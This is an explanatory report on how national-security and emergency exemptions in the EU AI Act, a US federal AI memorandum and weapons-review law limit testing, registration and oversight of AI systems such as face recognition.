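# National-security and emergency exemptions in AI rules, and what they do to oversight

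## What do AI rules require, and what forms can an exemption take?

Laws and official policies on artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly require checks before people rely on an AI system. These checks range from technical tests to entries in an official register. Many of the same rules include exemptions, which free a use, user or system from all or part of a rule. Some exemptions protect national-security work, and others let urgent uses begin before the checks are complete. *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (Cheverton, 2025) cites a count of more than 930 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions and finds that the most wide-ranging frameworks exclude military and related uses.

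Two texts illustrate most of what follows. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, binds both companies and public bodies. Legislators amended it in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current wording. The nearest counterpart in the United States is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. It is an executive instruction, not a statute, and binds only federal agencies. It replaced an earlier memorandum, and by its own terms it "does not create rights or obligations for the public".

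### The duties

Mandatory evaluation is a legal duty to test or assess an AI system or model, usually before its use or release. The AI Act places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include listed uses such as biometric identification. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the provider (the body that develops the system or markets it under its own name) must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before sale or first use, against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, because otherwise a provider could see an error rate and then decide that it was good enough. A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether the system meets these requirements.

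Providers must enter high-risk systems in an EU database before sale or first use, and public authorities must register their use of these systems, as the European Commission's *Article 49* sets out. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy such a system, according to the Council of the European Union (2024). After deployment, providers must report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include deaths, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

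The American duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. For these uses, the Office of Management and Budget sets seven minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, a way to appeal to a human, and a way to give feedback. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or model must test the system from outside, for instance by querying it and observing the outputs. The agency must stop any use that does not comply. Unlike the European scheme, none of the seven practices requires an agency to report incidents to an outside body.

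### What evaluation is meant to achieve

The most obvious aim of testing is to find defects before they hurt anyone. In face recognition, for example, an officer who sees one match cannot tell how often the system is wrong, or whether it is wrong more often for some groups than for others. Only a formal test on many faces can show that. Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, a 2023 critique, cited six reported cases in which police use of face recognition had led to the false arrest and jailing of Black people.

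Evaluation also informs outsiders, including regulators, courts, journalists and the people a system affects. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shortened some register entries but still called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists says that risk assessments, inventories and recourse processes play a large part in building trust in government AI in the United States.

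AI rules can also make officials answerable for their decisions. Under the American memorandum, a reviewer who took no part in development must comment on the impact assessment, the comments must reach the official who decides, and that official must sign to accept the risk, so a later auditor can see who accepted it. The reviewer is only modestly independent, though, since they work for the same agency, and the Office of Management and Budget wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk.

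An agency can achieve one of these aims without the other, for example by testing a system thoroughly for defects but keeping the results secret. How much harm an exemption does therefore depends on which aim it sacrifices, and that varies a good deal with the exemption's form.

### Six forms of exemption and one face-recognition system

Suppose a company sells a system that compares faces from street cameras with a watchlist, and three organisations in one European city use identical copies of it. The intelligence service uses it to look for foreign agents. The police switch it on during an armed attack at a railway station. A private security contractor runs it, sometimes for those authorities and sometimes for a shopping centre.

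The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so the intelligence service needs no permission under it. This is a scope exclusion, meaning that the rule does not cover that category of use at all. Lawmakers define the category, but in practice the service decides for itself whether its use qualifies, and the Act does not require it to submit that decision to anyone or keep a record of it. The exclusion lasts as long as the purpose does. It also covers the contractor while it works for the service, because the exclusion applies whether a public or a private entity does the work, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* confirms. The American memorandum has two such exclusions. One is for AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category of government information systems for intelligence, military command, weapons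 and similar functions. The other exempts intelligence agencies from the seven practices, although the Office of Management and Budget encourages them to follow the practices anyway.

Exclusion by definition is less visible. A rule covers "high-impact" or "high-risk" AI, and someone concludes that a given system is neither. An American federal police agency might argue that a face match is only a lead for a detective to check, and so not a principal basis for any decision. The Office of Management and Budget has partly addressed this argument by presuming that biometric identification in law enforcement is high-impact and holding that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can reverse the decision, and the agency must publish a summary where the law allows. The EU similarly lets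 a provider conclude that a system in a listed high-risk area poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. The provider must document and register that conclusion, and systems that profile people do not qualify.

A written record is required only for systems that come close to a listed category. If the contractor uses the cameras at a staff entrance to compare each employee with that employee's own badge photograph, the AI Act classes this as verification, a one-to-one check. The limits on remote identification then don't apply, and nobody has to record why.

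With a waiver, the duty applies until an official lifts it for one system or use. Under the American memorandum, only the Chief AI Officer can do this. The officer must first find in writing, from a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, that compliance would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must also report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary where the law allows. The exemption is well documented on paper, but the officer belongs to the agency that benefits, and nothing limits the number of renewals. It also wouldn't help officers in the middle of an attack, because the written finding has to come before the waiver. The EU gives the power to a body further from the user. Under *Article 46* of the AI Act, a market surveillance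 authority (the national regulator for products) may admit a high-risk system for a limited period before its conformity assessment is complete.

The memorandum also exempts pilot programmes from the seven practices if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the Chief AI Officer certifies them, but it sets no numerical limit on scale or duration. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out "when possible", but this is generally not possible for a crowd walking past street cameras.

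A deferral keeps a duty in place but delays when it applies. The European Union, for example, has postponed most duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. So in December 2026 the AI Act does not yet require the seller of the face-recognition system to test it. If the police have the system in service before the new start date, they and the seller have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The shopping centre's version may never come under the rules, because a system already on the market by the start date is covered only if its design changes significantly, and the same applies to later units of the same model. A deferral without an end date is hard to distinguish from an exclusion. The American memorandum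 used a simpler deferral, giving agencies a year to document the seven practices, which ended in April 2026.

The police at the railway station rely on after-the-fact authorisation, which lets a user seek permission after an urgent use has begun. The AI Act bans live face recognition by police in public places, with three narrow exceptions, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* examines. Where national law permits such a use, a court or an independent authority must normally approve it beforehand, but in an urgent case the police may start at once and apply within 24 hours. This form of exemption leaves a request and a ruling by someone other than the person who wanted the cameras on. The ban and its exceptions have applied since February 2025, so the deferral does not affect them. They also bind the contractor when it runs the cameras for the police, because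 the Act's definition of law enforcement includes work on the authorities' behalf.

Under a secrecy exemption, unlike the other forms, the user performs the duty but withholds the result from the public. Once the duty applies, the police must register the face-recognition system, but in a secure section of the EU database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open. The entry is also shorter than the one other users must file. A classified annex, the part of an official report that only readers with security clearance can see, works the same way. Regulators can still look for defects and ask who was responsible, but the public learns nothing, and Article 49 sets no date for disclosure.

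| Form | In the hypothetical | Who decides | Record | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | Intelligence service, or contractor working for it | Lawmakers draw the line; the user applies it | None required | When the purpose or the law changes |
| Exclusion by definition | Contractor checks staff against badge photographs | Provider or user, by classifying the system | Only for systems near a listed category | When the use or its classification changes |
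| Waiver | US federal police agency skips testing | The agency's Chief AI Officer | Written finding, report, public summary where lawful | Lapses without yearly recertification; no limit on renewals |
| Deferral | System in service before 2 December 2027 | Lawmakers | None for the individual system | August 2030 for public authorities; possibly never for private users |
| After-the-fact authorisation | Police during the attack | Court or independent authority | Request and ruling | On refusal, or when the approved period runs out |
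| Secrecy | Police entry in the EU database | Lawmakers | Full duty met, access restricted | No date set |

### Purpose and time

National-security exemptions depend on what a system is for or who uses it. The EU exclusion depends on the system's purpose. In the United States, the exemption for intelligence agencies depends on the user, and the exemption for national security systems depends on the function of the larger system that the AI is part of. None of these conditions ends on a set date, so nothing prompts anyone to reconsider the exemption.

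Emergency exemptions postpone a required check when there isn't time to do it before the system is used. Under the European Commission's *Recital 35*, for example, live face recognition should in principle be authorised before use, with exceptions for urgency. The reason for the exemption ends when the urgency does, so a rule can set a deadline by which the user must complete the check.

Emergency and purpose-based exemptions tend to go wrong in different places. With an emergency exemption, it can be unclear what counts as urgent and whether anyone enforces the deadline. With a purpose-based exemption, the boundary can be unclear, particularly for dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military or security uses. Cheverton describes such boundaries as porous at best. Unlike the critics, she fears that civil rules will spread into defence by shaping what suppliers build and what it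 costs. The AI company PrimerAI sponsored her report, but her point about the boundary applies whether civil rules spread into defence or exemptions spread into civilian use.

In the railway station example, the armed attack is a security matter in the ordinary sense of the word. But the AI Act's definition of law enforcement, in Osborne Clarke's text, includes preventing threats to public security, so the police remain subject to the Act and get only an exemption with a deadline. If the intelligence service searches for the same gunman through the same cameras, the Act requires no authorisation and sets no deadline, though national surveillance law may. The Act defines law enforcement but not national security, so a joint operation by the two bodies could be read as either.

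## Why do lawmakers exempt national-security uses?

Lawmakers and officials give five main reasons for these exemptions: the legislature may lack authority over security, disclosure could help adversaries, other law already applies, delay could lead to deaths or the loss of military advantage, and civilian tests may not suit military tasks. All five have some force, but a good reason to treat security uses differently may justify only a different regulator, a confidential evaluation or a faster procedure, rather than a full exclusion. Only the first reason, lack of authority, supports a full exclusion, and only from that legislature's own laws.

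### Authority over security

The EU's legislators explained why the AI Act excludes national-security uses in Recital 24 of its preamble. One reason, according to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states alone. On this view, an EU rule on how a national intelligence service must test its software would exceed the Union's powers, even if the rule were sensible. Voters also hold their own government responsible when a security service fails or abuses its powers, which is a reason to let that government and its parliament set the rules.

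This argument is sound, but it concerns only who may regulate and gives a national parliament no reason to exempt its own intelligence service. The legislators seem to have expected national rules to fill the gap, because they also relied on "specific national rules applicable to those activities", but they set no minimum for what those rules should contain. The best reply is therefore that member states should impose the duty themselves. This leaves the EU exclusion in place but defeats any attempt to use the same argument for a wider exemption.

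In the United States, the president directs both civilian and security agencies, so a lack of authority doesn't explain the exemption. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered officials to write a separate policy for AI in national security systems and to keep it as consistent with the civilian memorandum as they judged appropriate. In effect, this gives those systems a different regulator but leaves some kind of duty in place.

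### Disclosure to adversaries

A test report on a military or intelligence system is partly a list of the system's weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes "evasion attacks", in which someone alters an object's appearance so that an AI system misclassifies it, for example by mistaking a school bus for a military transport. An adversary who knew how a system's error rate varied with lighting, angle or paint would know which disguises to try.

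In her Atlantic Council study, Cheverton extends the worry to civilian registers. Even if a register left out models built for defence, which would be easy to do, it could include commercial or open-source models that defence tools often use. She argues that those entries could create a security risk if hostile actors gained access.

Because the danger depends on who reads the results, this argument justifies confidential evaluation by people with security clearance, but not forgoing evaluation. The White House accepted this in NSPM-11, which provides for a classified annex but also requires defence and intelligence officials to produce standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels". Governments can also disclose their procedures without disclosing their findings. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac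 and Rain Liivoja recommend this for weapons reviews. Some governments already do so. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting in Geneva where officials presented their national practices.

Even confidential evaluation carries a risk of leaks, which grows with each additional evaluator, so a security service can reasonably ask for only a few. Outsiders also can't judge the quality of evaluations they aren't allowed to see. Buchan reports that secrecy around weapons reviews has led to doubts about whether states conduct them rigorously, or at all.

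### Existing law and the Article 36 review

The EU's legislators also called public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in lethal force and other military activities. Product-safety law requires sellers to reduce the risk of harm, so it is hard to apply to weapons, which are meant to cause harm. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has detailed rules on whom and what a military force may attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes this law, confirms in its *Frequently asked questions* that it applies to AI in warfare.

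This body of law has its own check on weapons before they are used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The duty begins while the state is studying or developing the weapon.

A reviewer first decides whether the item falls into one of the three categories and whether it is new. The reviewer then checks its normal or expected use against bans on particular weapons, such as chemical weapons, general bans on weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and any other rule of international law that binds the state. According to Buchan, the evidence includes test results, computer modelling, technical specifications and, for AI, how developers trained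 the system. The reviewer can clear the weapon, reject it or attach conditions, such as defensive use only or direct human control at all times.

The review produces legal advice, and the reviewer depends on technical tests that other people ran. Buchan points out that an AI system might distinguish combatants from civilians very well in tests, but if nobody can explain how it does so, its compliance with the law may be partly luck.

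Some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons when the Protocol was being drafted, but the idea did not win wide support, according to Goussac and Liivoja. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons in whatever form it chooses. Buchan lists the possible reviewers as standing committees, temporary committees, single defence officials and even battlefield commanders with legal advisers, though a commander would often lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI system. In the United States, the Pentagon requires an authorised attorney to conduct the review, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

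Researchers can name only about twenty states that hold such reviews. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate of fewer than 20. *International Law and Weapons Review* (Jevglevskaja) counted at least twenty, compared with nine that had confirmed a procedure to the ICRC by 2006. Two of the twenty, Israel and the United States, have not joined the Protocol, so by that count about 18 of its 174 parties, or roughly one in ten, had a confirmed process when Jevglevskaja wrote. The evidence for some of the twenty is thin. Russia, Italy and Finland are on the list because they told other governments at arms-control talks that they comply. On the other hand, some states may rely on reviews by others, and some may not publicise their own. Detailed accounts are scarcer. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) described the procedures of nine states from their answers to a questionnaire.

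Most surveillance and intelligence analysis falls outside the review because it is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. Buchan adopts a common definition of a "means" as equipment that isn't a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. A surveillance system therefore counts as a means only if it collects and processes information that the force uses for targeting. Buchan would include Israel's Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants for human analysts to vet as targets, but not AI that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. The United States applies a narrower test and reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

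In peacetime, the intelligence service that looks for foreign agents through street cameras isn't selecting anyone to attack, so Article 36 doesn't require a review of its face-recognition system. Yet the ICRC counts surveillance and intelligence analysis as military AI when armed forces use them. Goussac and Liivoja would narrow the gap by asking whether international law regulates what a system does, even if the system isn't a weapon. They propose this as better practice, though, and most states don't seem to review even their weapons.

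Existing law justifies a different regulator for weapons. A state that conducts serious Article 36 reviews can fairly argue that a civilian product regulator would add little, but the argument is much weaker for a state that conducts none, and it hardly supports an exemption for intelligence work. Defenders could point out that the law of armed conflict binds a force whether or not anyone reviewed its weapons, but rules on how soldiers may use a system don't show in advance whether it works.

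The ICRC, the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with this law, wants more of it even for weapons. ICRC (2026) urged states to open negotiations on a new protocol on autonomous weapons at that year's review conference of the UN convention on conventional weapons. Progress has been slow. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that many international discussions of AI, peace and security in 2025 were still about terminology and key concerns.

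### The cost of delay

The US Department of War (2026), the renamed Pentagon, makes the bluntest case for speed. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully behave as its users intend. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove and created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He also wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he called such barriers "operational risks" in a speech that month.

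Ukraine provides better evidence for the argument. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) explains that Ukraine uses cheap drones to make up for shortages of tanks and artillery. Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so AI takes over part of the attack. Any advantage this gives may last only months before the enemy finds a countermeasure. If testing took a year, soldiers would go without the drone in the meantime, and it might no longer work against the enemy once approved. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose regulation of AI in defence.

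Traditional military procurement is too slow for AI. The US Air Force conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011. The defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI products take weeks or months. Both companies have a commercial interest in faster purchasing, but the difference in timescales is real.

A system that fails in combat can also get people killed, so how much testing is worth the wait depends on the odds in each case. Not all national-security work is urgent, either. A drone unit under attack may have only days to adapt, but an agency that has used the same tool to sort intercepted messages for three years has had time to test it. Urgency therefore justifies a faster procedure, and perhaps permission to begin before the checks are complete, but not an exclusion that covers urgent and routine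 uses alike.

Governments that want speed have generally kept some form of evaluation. Ukraine reportedly requires a legal and ethical review of technologies that seek funding or buyers through Brave1, its state-led defence technology programme, although Goussac and Boulanin found few details of how that review works. In November 2025, the British defence ministry's AI centre launched a pilot of the AI Model Arena, a standard platform that compares models with the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security, so staff need not design a new test for every purchase. The White House required "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" in the same memorandum that called for rapid adoption.

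It is harder to say whether a compressed procedure tests enough. In 2023 the Pentagon began the Replicator initiative, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Its policy on autonomous weapons still required realistic tests and approval by senior officials. Goussac and Boulanin could not establish from public documents how officials reconciled those requirements with the schedule. Governments' own practice is therefore a sound argument against full exclusion, but it doesn't show that quick evaluations are good ones.

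Hegseth's waiver board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it could not waive a testing duty that Congress wrote into statute.

### Different tasks, different tests

The EU's legislators also cited the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security. Civilian evaluations usually depend on the developer being able to describe the intended use and test the system in similar conditions. Armed forces may not know where they will fight next, and their opponents will deliberately create conditions that the developer never tested. Civilian standards for acceptable harm also make little sense for weapons designed to cause harm.

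The technical evidence supports the claim that the tests fit badly, but existing military tests also fit AI badly. According to Goussac and Boulanin, armed forces refined their methods on aircraft, missiles and vehicles, which give predictable outputs for the same inputs. Evaluators of machine-learning systems depend mainly on simulations and field trials, which show only some of the ways a system might fail.

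*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Broader training data may not solve the problem, because engineers who test and adjust a system only in temperate Europe may unintentionally tune it to European conditions. The system may then perform poorly in the tropics, even if it was trained on data from many climates. The paper also finds that current certification procedures offer little guidance on measures specific to AI.

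This is an argument for tests that suit the task, and possibly for a specialist regulator to run them. It does not justify an exemption from testing, because a system that behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar places needs more scrutiny than a predictable one. The White House has opted for such tests, ordering standard test methods for national-security AI and planning a dedicated test range. Goussac and Boulanin add that states need their own capacity, or a trusted third party's, to check suppliers' claims about a product.

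The argument is even weaker for dual-use systems. An intelligence service and a shopping centre may accept different error rates from a face-recognition system, but both need to know how often it matches the wrong person, and one test could measure that for both.

### How civilian rules affect exempt users

An exemption may also give security agencies less freedom than it appears to. Cheverton, who spent fifteen years at the British defence ministry, describes several ways civilian rules could still affect exempt agencies. Armed forces buy from companies that also sell to civilians, so rules on general-purpose models can change what those companies offer everyone. Competition law could break up a major supplier, and privacy or copyright law could restrict the data available for training.

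She adds that although the law of armed conflict governs military operations, judges could apply civil law to a defence agency's other work, for instance when deciding who is liable for a fault. She also expects complex compliance procedures and conflicting technical standards to add costs that someone in the supply chain must pay. Restrictions on police use of AI could also make surveillance tools more expensive for intelligence agencies, because suppliers would sell fewer of them.

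Cheverton therefore advises defence and security agencies to take part in civilian rule-making instead of relying on their exemptions. She wants them to align their technical standards with civilian ones as far as possible, and to adopt civilian tools for risk assessment and safety assurance. This would cut costs and help where military and civilian users share a space, such as airspace. She also wants them to contribute more to debates about policing, data sharing between allies and generative AI, where she expects effects in the medium term. For registers, data protection, copyright, competition law and liability, where the effects are less certain, she recommends monitoring. She presents all of these effects as possible and does not measure them.

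Her reasoning also implies, though she does not emphasise it, that when a supplier sells the same product to civilian and exempt buyers, the exempt buyers benefit from tests that civilian law requires. In the face-recognition example, once the AI Act's testing duties apply to the seller, the results will also hold for the intelligence service's identical copy. But the seller will test for the uses it has in mind, so it won't test the service's own watchlist or what officers do after a match. A system that the service builds for itself may get no civilian testing at all.

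## How far do the exclusions in the EU AI Act and other AI laws reach?

A security service benefits from civilian tests only if the seller has to carry them out. In the EU, whether the seller must do so depends on Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which excludes military, defence and national-security uses, and on Recital 24, which explains the exclusion. Courts use recitals to interpret articles, but recitals cannot override them. Together, Article 2(3) and Recital 24 give users of AI a broad exclusion and sellers a much narrower one.

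### The wording of Article 2(3)

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells them, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes (*Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the 2024 text). That wording ties the exclusion to particular uses, so software that is exempt while an army uses it can come under the Act once a police force does.

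The word "exclusively" limits sellers much more than users. A company that offers its product to both armies and police forces is not selling it exclusively for an excluded purpose, so it must comply with the Act. But under Recital 24, an intelligence service may use a civilian product for national security, with or without modifying it, and stay outside the Act. The service can meet the test easily because it can usually describe any single use as having a single purpose.

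The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" affects security bodies as well as contractors. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) confirm that the exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, so a security body's other work is not exempt. A defence ministry that used AI to rank applicants for catering jobs would probably have to comply, though it might argue that all its staffing serves defence. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

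Two less prominent parts of Article 2(3) widen the exclusion. The Act normally applies to a foreign company if people in the EU use its AI system's output, but not if they use that output only for military, defence or national security purposes. An American firm could therefore use AI to analyse satellite images at home and send the results to a European defence ministry without coming under the Act. The article also excludes "areas outside the scope of Union law" and protects member states' powers over national security "in any event". A government could rely on this wording if a use did not qualify for the main exclusion, for instance because it was not quite exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

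Other exclusions in Article 2 come with conditions that this one lacks. Foreign public authorities that cooperate with European police fall outside the Act only if they provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights, which the Commission says national regulators must assess. The Act also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. For example, the Commission says a municipality that tests face recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival would have to follow the Act's rules.

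### Four cases

If a company develops software that picks out tanks in drone footage and sells it only to armies, both the sale and the use of the software fall outside the Act. The exclusion was less clear in an earlier draft, which justified it partly by reference to lethal force. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether it covered products that companies developed on their own initiative, or missions such as peacekeeping. Under the final wording, a product sold exclusively for military purposes is excluded, whoever started the project. The question about missions is only partly settled. Recital 24 extends the exclusion beyond lethal force to other "military and defence activities", but it lists humanitarian purposes among those the Act does cover. An army that used the drone software to look for flood survivors would therefore seem to come under the Act for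 that mission.

If a police force borrows the same software to follow suspects' cars, even for a week, the Act applies from that moment. The police, as the user, must ensure that the system complies, and the Commission expects them to check this before they begin. If they make the system high-risk by changing its purpose, the Act can treat them as its provider, so they might also take on the seller's duties. This will matter more from December 2027, when most high-risk duties start to apply.

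The police may find it hard to comply. A conformity assessment needs information about design and training data that only the developer holds, and some of it may be classified. The journalist Raluca Besliu asked several specialists about this problem for *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (2026). Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi argued that an assessment at the point of civilian use comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards. Those standards may well catch technical faults, but they need not cover everything the AI Act requires, such as representative training data. If the police cannot get the information, they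 cannot lawfully use the tool. That is a strict rule, but its effect depends on whether anyone notices the transfer.

Besliu found that no single EU institution can track AI systems that the European Defence Fund has paid for once the projects end. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that". FaRADAI, an €18 million project, develops AI for military settings with little data, and the €13.5 million EU-GUARDIAN project automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Companies in both projects, Hensoldt and Indra, also develop dual-use AI. Hensoldt said that its mission computers and military sensors had not gone into civilian use. Besliu's reporting shows conditions in which military AI could move into civilian use, but it doesn't confirm any case in which a funded system did.

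The opposite case is an intelligence service that adopts a civilian tool. For example, a company might sell software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, and a service might buy it to rank potential informants. The seller keeps its duties under the Act, but the service has none and can retrain the software on its own files. The seller may never learn of the new use, and the service need not record it, so this case leaves the least trace of the four.

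The last case is a product that a company sells for both purposes from the start. The Commission's example is remote biometric identification, which includes the face-recognition system described earlier. A company that offers such a system for law enforcement and national security must make it comply with the Act, but an intelligence service's use of it is excluded.

Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, reasons that such suppliers would need at least two versions, one that complies and one that does not. She doubts that a version solely for security customers would be profitable, and suggests that the exclusion may be more of "a power play" than a rule anyone uses. Her argument is plausible for a small company with mixed customers, but much weaker for one with large defence contracts. It also concerns only sellers. An intelligence service is exempt from the duties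 that the Act places on users, whichever version it buys. Article 2(3) also does not define how different two versions must be, so a company might try to sell nearly the same product under a second name and a separate contract.

### General-purpose models

Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems", while the two research exclusions in the same article cover "AI systems or AI models". The difference matters because the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, the broadly capable models on which other companies build products. Duties on a model fall on its developer, while duties on a system can also reach the organisation that uses it (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

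On a literal reading, legislators mentioned models wherever they wanted to exclude them, so a developer would owe the Act's model duties even for a model made only for defence ministries. But the national-security exclusion may have left out models by accident. It was already in the 2022 negotiating position of the Council, where member governments negotiate EU laws. SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that the text at that stage dealt with general-purpose AI *systems*. A government could also rely on the opening words of Article 2(3), which exclude areas outside EU law from the Act without mentioning systems or models.

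The dispute makes no difference for most commercial models. A company that sells a model to the general public is not selling it exclusively for security purposes, so it would have to comply on either reading. If an intelligence service builds an application on that model, the application is a system and falls outside the Act, but the developer still has duties for the underlying model. The dispute matters for a model, or a special version of one, that a developer supplies solely to security customers. A ministry that trains a model for its own use may fall outside the Act for a different reason, because the Act applies to providers who place general-purpose models on the market, which the ministry may never do.

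### Article 4(2) and the two rulings of 2020

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states. The Court of Justice interprets this provision more narrowly than governments, which have often treated it as excluding EU law from national security.

The Court gave its main rulings on the point in October 2020. *Privacy International* (C-623/17) concerned British security agencies that obtained communications data in bulk from telecoms companies. *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), joined with two similar cases, concerned French and Belgian laws that made such companies store their customers' data. Digital Watch's *CJEU rules bulk data collection by EU national agencies illegal* reports that national law may not require companies to hand over or store everyone's traffic and location data, whether to fight crime or to protect national security, except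 where a member state faces a serious threat.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *La Quadrature du Net* that a national-security aim does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. The court looked at who was handling the data. The ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law on confidential communications, regulates telecoms companies. It applies when a government orders a company to store data, because the company does the processing. When a state intercepts communications itself and imposes no duty on a company, the directive does not apply. National law then governs, subject to EU rules on police data where they are relevant.

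The exception for serious threats allows a government to order companies to retain all their users' data if a threat to national security is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The Court of Justice of the European Union required that each order last only as long as strictly necessary, although a government may renew it. A court or an independent body must also be able to review the order and give a binding decision on whether the threat exists. Article 2(3) of the AI Act sets no time limit and requires no such review.

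### How the exclusion entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only AI systems for exclusively military purposes. Eighteen governments then sent written comments, and Slovenia, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, drafted a compromise. In a progress report that November, the Council described the explicit exclusion of national security as the main change to the law's scope. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported a year later that the exemptions reflected the will of "a number of Member States".

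In their article *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou write that the two court rulings probably prompted the clause. Earlier in 2021, governments had put almost the same words into their position on a proposed ePrivacy Regulation, which would have excluded national-security operations "regardless of who is carrying out those activities". The phrase would have removed the distinction between companies and the state that the Court had relied on. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou add that a group of governments led by France refused to give way in the AI Act negotiations.

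Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* supports this account. Its reporters analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of member states' ambassadors, spoke to several people who had been present, and concluded that France "strategically engineered amendments" to the Act. France also had existing practices to protect. According to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, a 2015 law gave it broad powers to run algorithms over large sets of metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. French judges had also resisted the Court. Turmo's *National Security Concerns as an Exception to EU Standards on Data Protection* describes how the country's highest administrative court responded to *La Quadrature du Net* by insisting on reviewing the EU standards against a national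 understanding of security.

Civil-society groups led the opposition. In *The AI Act should not contain exemptions for 'national security'*, published in EUobserver, a staff member of ECNL asked the Commission and the European Parliament to remedy the Council's change, arguing that national security has no strict, agreed definition, so any exemption for it is vague and open to abuse. The European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology also criticised the exclusion, but it survived the final negotiations between the Council and Parliament.

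### Does the exclusion conflict with the rulings?

Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) of the AI Act ignores the distinction the EU Court of Justice draws between purely governmental action and action that involves private companies. She also holds that the Court's case law is part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above the Act.

Governments can draw a good reply from the ruling. In 2006 the Court of Justice of the European Union had decided that airlines' transfers of passenger data to a foreign government for security reasons fell outside the EU's 1995 data-protection directive, even though private companies made the transfers. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court said it was deciding differently because the 1995 directive had "broader wording" that excluded security processing whoever carried it out, whereas the ePrivacy Directive did not. Article 2(3) of the AI Act closely resembles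 the 1995 wording, so the Court could accept that legislators chose to give the Act a narrower scope.

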